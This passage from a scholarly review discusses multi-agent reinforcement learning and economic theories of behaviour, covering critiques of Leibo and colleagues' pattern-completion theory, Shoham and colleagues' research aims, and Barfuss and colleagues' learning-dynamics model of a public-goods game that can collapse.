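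The most serious worry is that pattern completion may rule out too little. If someone shares a windfall, we can say they acted as a generous person would, and if they keep it, we can say they acted as a shrewd person would. A theorist who chooses the pattern after seeing the action can explain almost any action this way. Rational-choice theory has the same fault if the theorist chooses the utility function afterwards. Researchers can avoid the problem in both theories by fixing the inputs before the test. For instance, they could train a model only on records of one society's daily life, then check how well it predicts offers in the ultimatum game there.

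The sixth premise also looks weak, because counting mechanisms does not show which theory assumes less. Pattern completion is a single mechanism, but a language model stores its culture in billions of parameters, which serve much of the same purpose as a utility function in the rival theory.

Leibo and colleagues have a stronger argument about changing preferences. If someone prefers rock music one year and electronic music the next, no fixed ranking of the two fits both years. An economist can make the ranking depend on what the person has heard before, but then has to specify that dependence by hand. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, new experiences change the person's memories and habits, and the preference changes with them.

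### When each assumption does harm

An assumption that is false of people may be harmless in a program. Shoham and colleagues complain that research on multi-agent learning often leaves its purpose unstated, and they distinguish five aims. The last column applies their distinction to the four assumptions:

| Aim | Question | Where the assumptions do harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | How can we find an equilibrium of this game? | Hardly at all, since the learners are only a method of calculation |
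| **Describing** | How do people or animals learn? | All four can mislead and need evidence |
| **Finding stable sets of learning rules** | Which rules are best replies to one another? | Players may never arrive at matching rules |
| **Prescribing for a team** | How should one designer's agents learn together? | Mainly when the shared reward omits something that matters |
| **Prescribing for a single agent** | How can an agent earn a high reward among others? | Co-players may not be rational, or may still be learning |

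Fudenberg and Levine say that economists care most about describing and predicting. They reject the third aim because it assumes that the learners start in equilibrium with each other, when the main question is whether they would reach it at all.

*Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* (Tamura and Morita, 2024) uses Q-learning to represent people who lack the rationality that game theory assumes. Q-learning may also be an unrealistic model of people, and only experiments like those of Erev and Roth can show whether people learn this way.

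When we design a single agent, the danger lies in wrong assumptions about its co-players. Shoham and colleagues give this example, where the first number is the row player's payoff:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Whatever the co-player chooses, Down earns the row player 1 more than Up. But if the row player keeps choosing Down, an attentive co-player learns to choose Left, and the row player earns 2. If the row player keeps choosing Up, the co-player learns to choose Right, and the row player earns 3. An independent learner can easily miss this higher payoff.

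An agent that expects its opponents to be perfectly rational can also do worse than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play randomly, which only breaks even on average against any opponent. Shoham and colleagues observe that the winners of real tournaments try to read their opponents instead. Fudenberg and Levine answer that the winners' strategies prove little, since somebody has to win, and that the proper test is whether the players as a whole behave as the equilibrium predicts. The two sides have different aims, and the equilibrium can correctly predict how the players behave as a whole even though a player who spots a weak opponent does better by departing from it.

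### Joining learning models with the study of collective action

In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues propose combining multi-agent reinforcement learning with complex systems science, which studies how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Complex-systems models of cooperation are simple enough to analyse mathematically, but they usually assume that agents copy more successful agents. This requires all agents to share a measure of success and see how well others are doing. Reinforcement learners need only their own rewards to learn, but simulations of them are slow, random and hard to interpret.

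Barfuss and colleagues therefore replace the simulation with an equation for the average learning step. The new probability of an action is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(α · δ)

where α is the learning rate and δ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Suppose an agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, δ is higher by 1 for cooperating, and α = 0.1. The agent's probability of cooperating then rises from 50% to 52.5%. By repeating this calculation from many starting points, researchers can map where a group will end up.

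They demonstrate the method with two agents in a public-goods game whose environment can collapse. Each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at every step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 per step, with only a 1% chance of recovery each time. The outcome depends on their discount factor γ:

- Below about 0.7, they always learn to defect.
- Above about 0.85, they always learn to cooperate.
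- In between, the result depends on how cooperative they are at the start.

The agents' history also matters. When the researchers slowly raised γ during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until about 0.7, so a temporary increase in patience could have a lasting effect. A list of equilibria would include both outcomes but would not show how agents move between them, or that learning becomes much slower near the switching point.

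The example drops the assumptions that agents know the game and that their co-players are rational, but it keeps a fixed reward. Leibo also co-authored this proposal, although its agents maximise an external reward, which the theory of appropriateness does without. Barfuss and colleagues want to make the agents' thinking more realistic by adding features such as curiosity, models of the world and beliefs about what others are thinking. They also want to extend the method to large groups of agents that differ from one another. They suggest checking its predictions against experiments with people and using real environmental and economic data to set the rules of the game.
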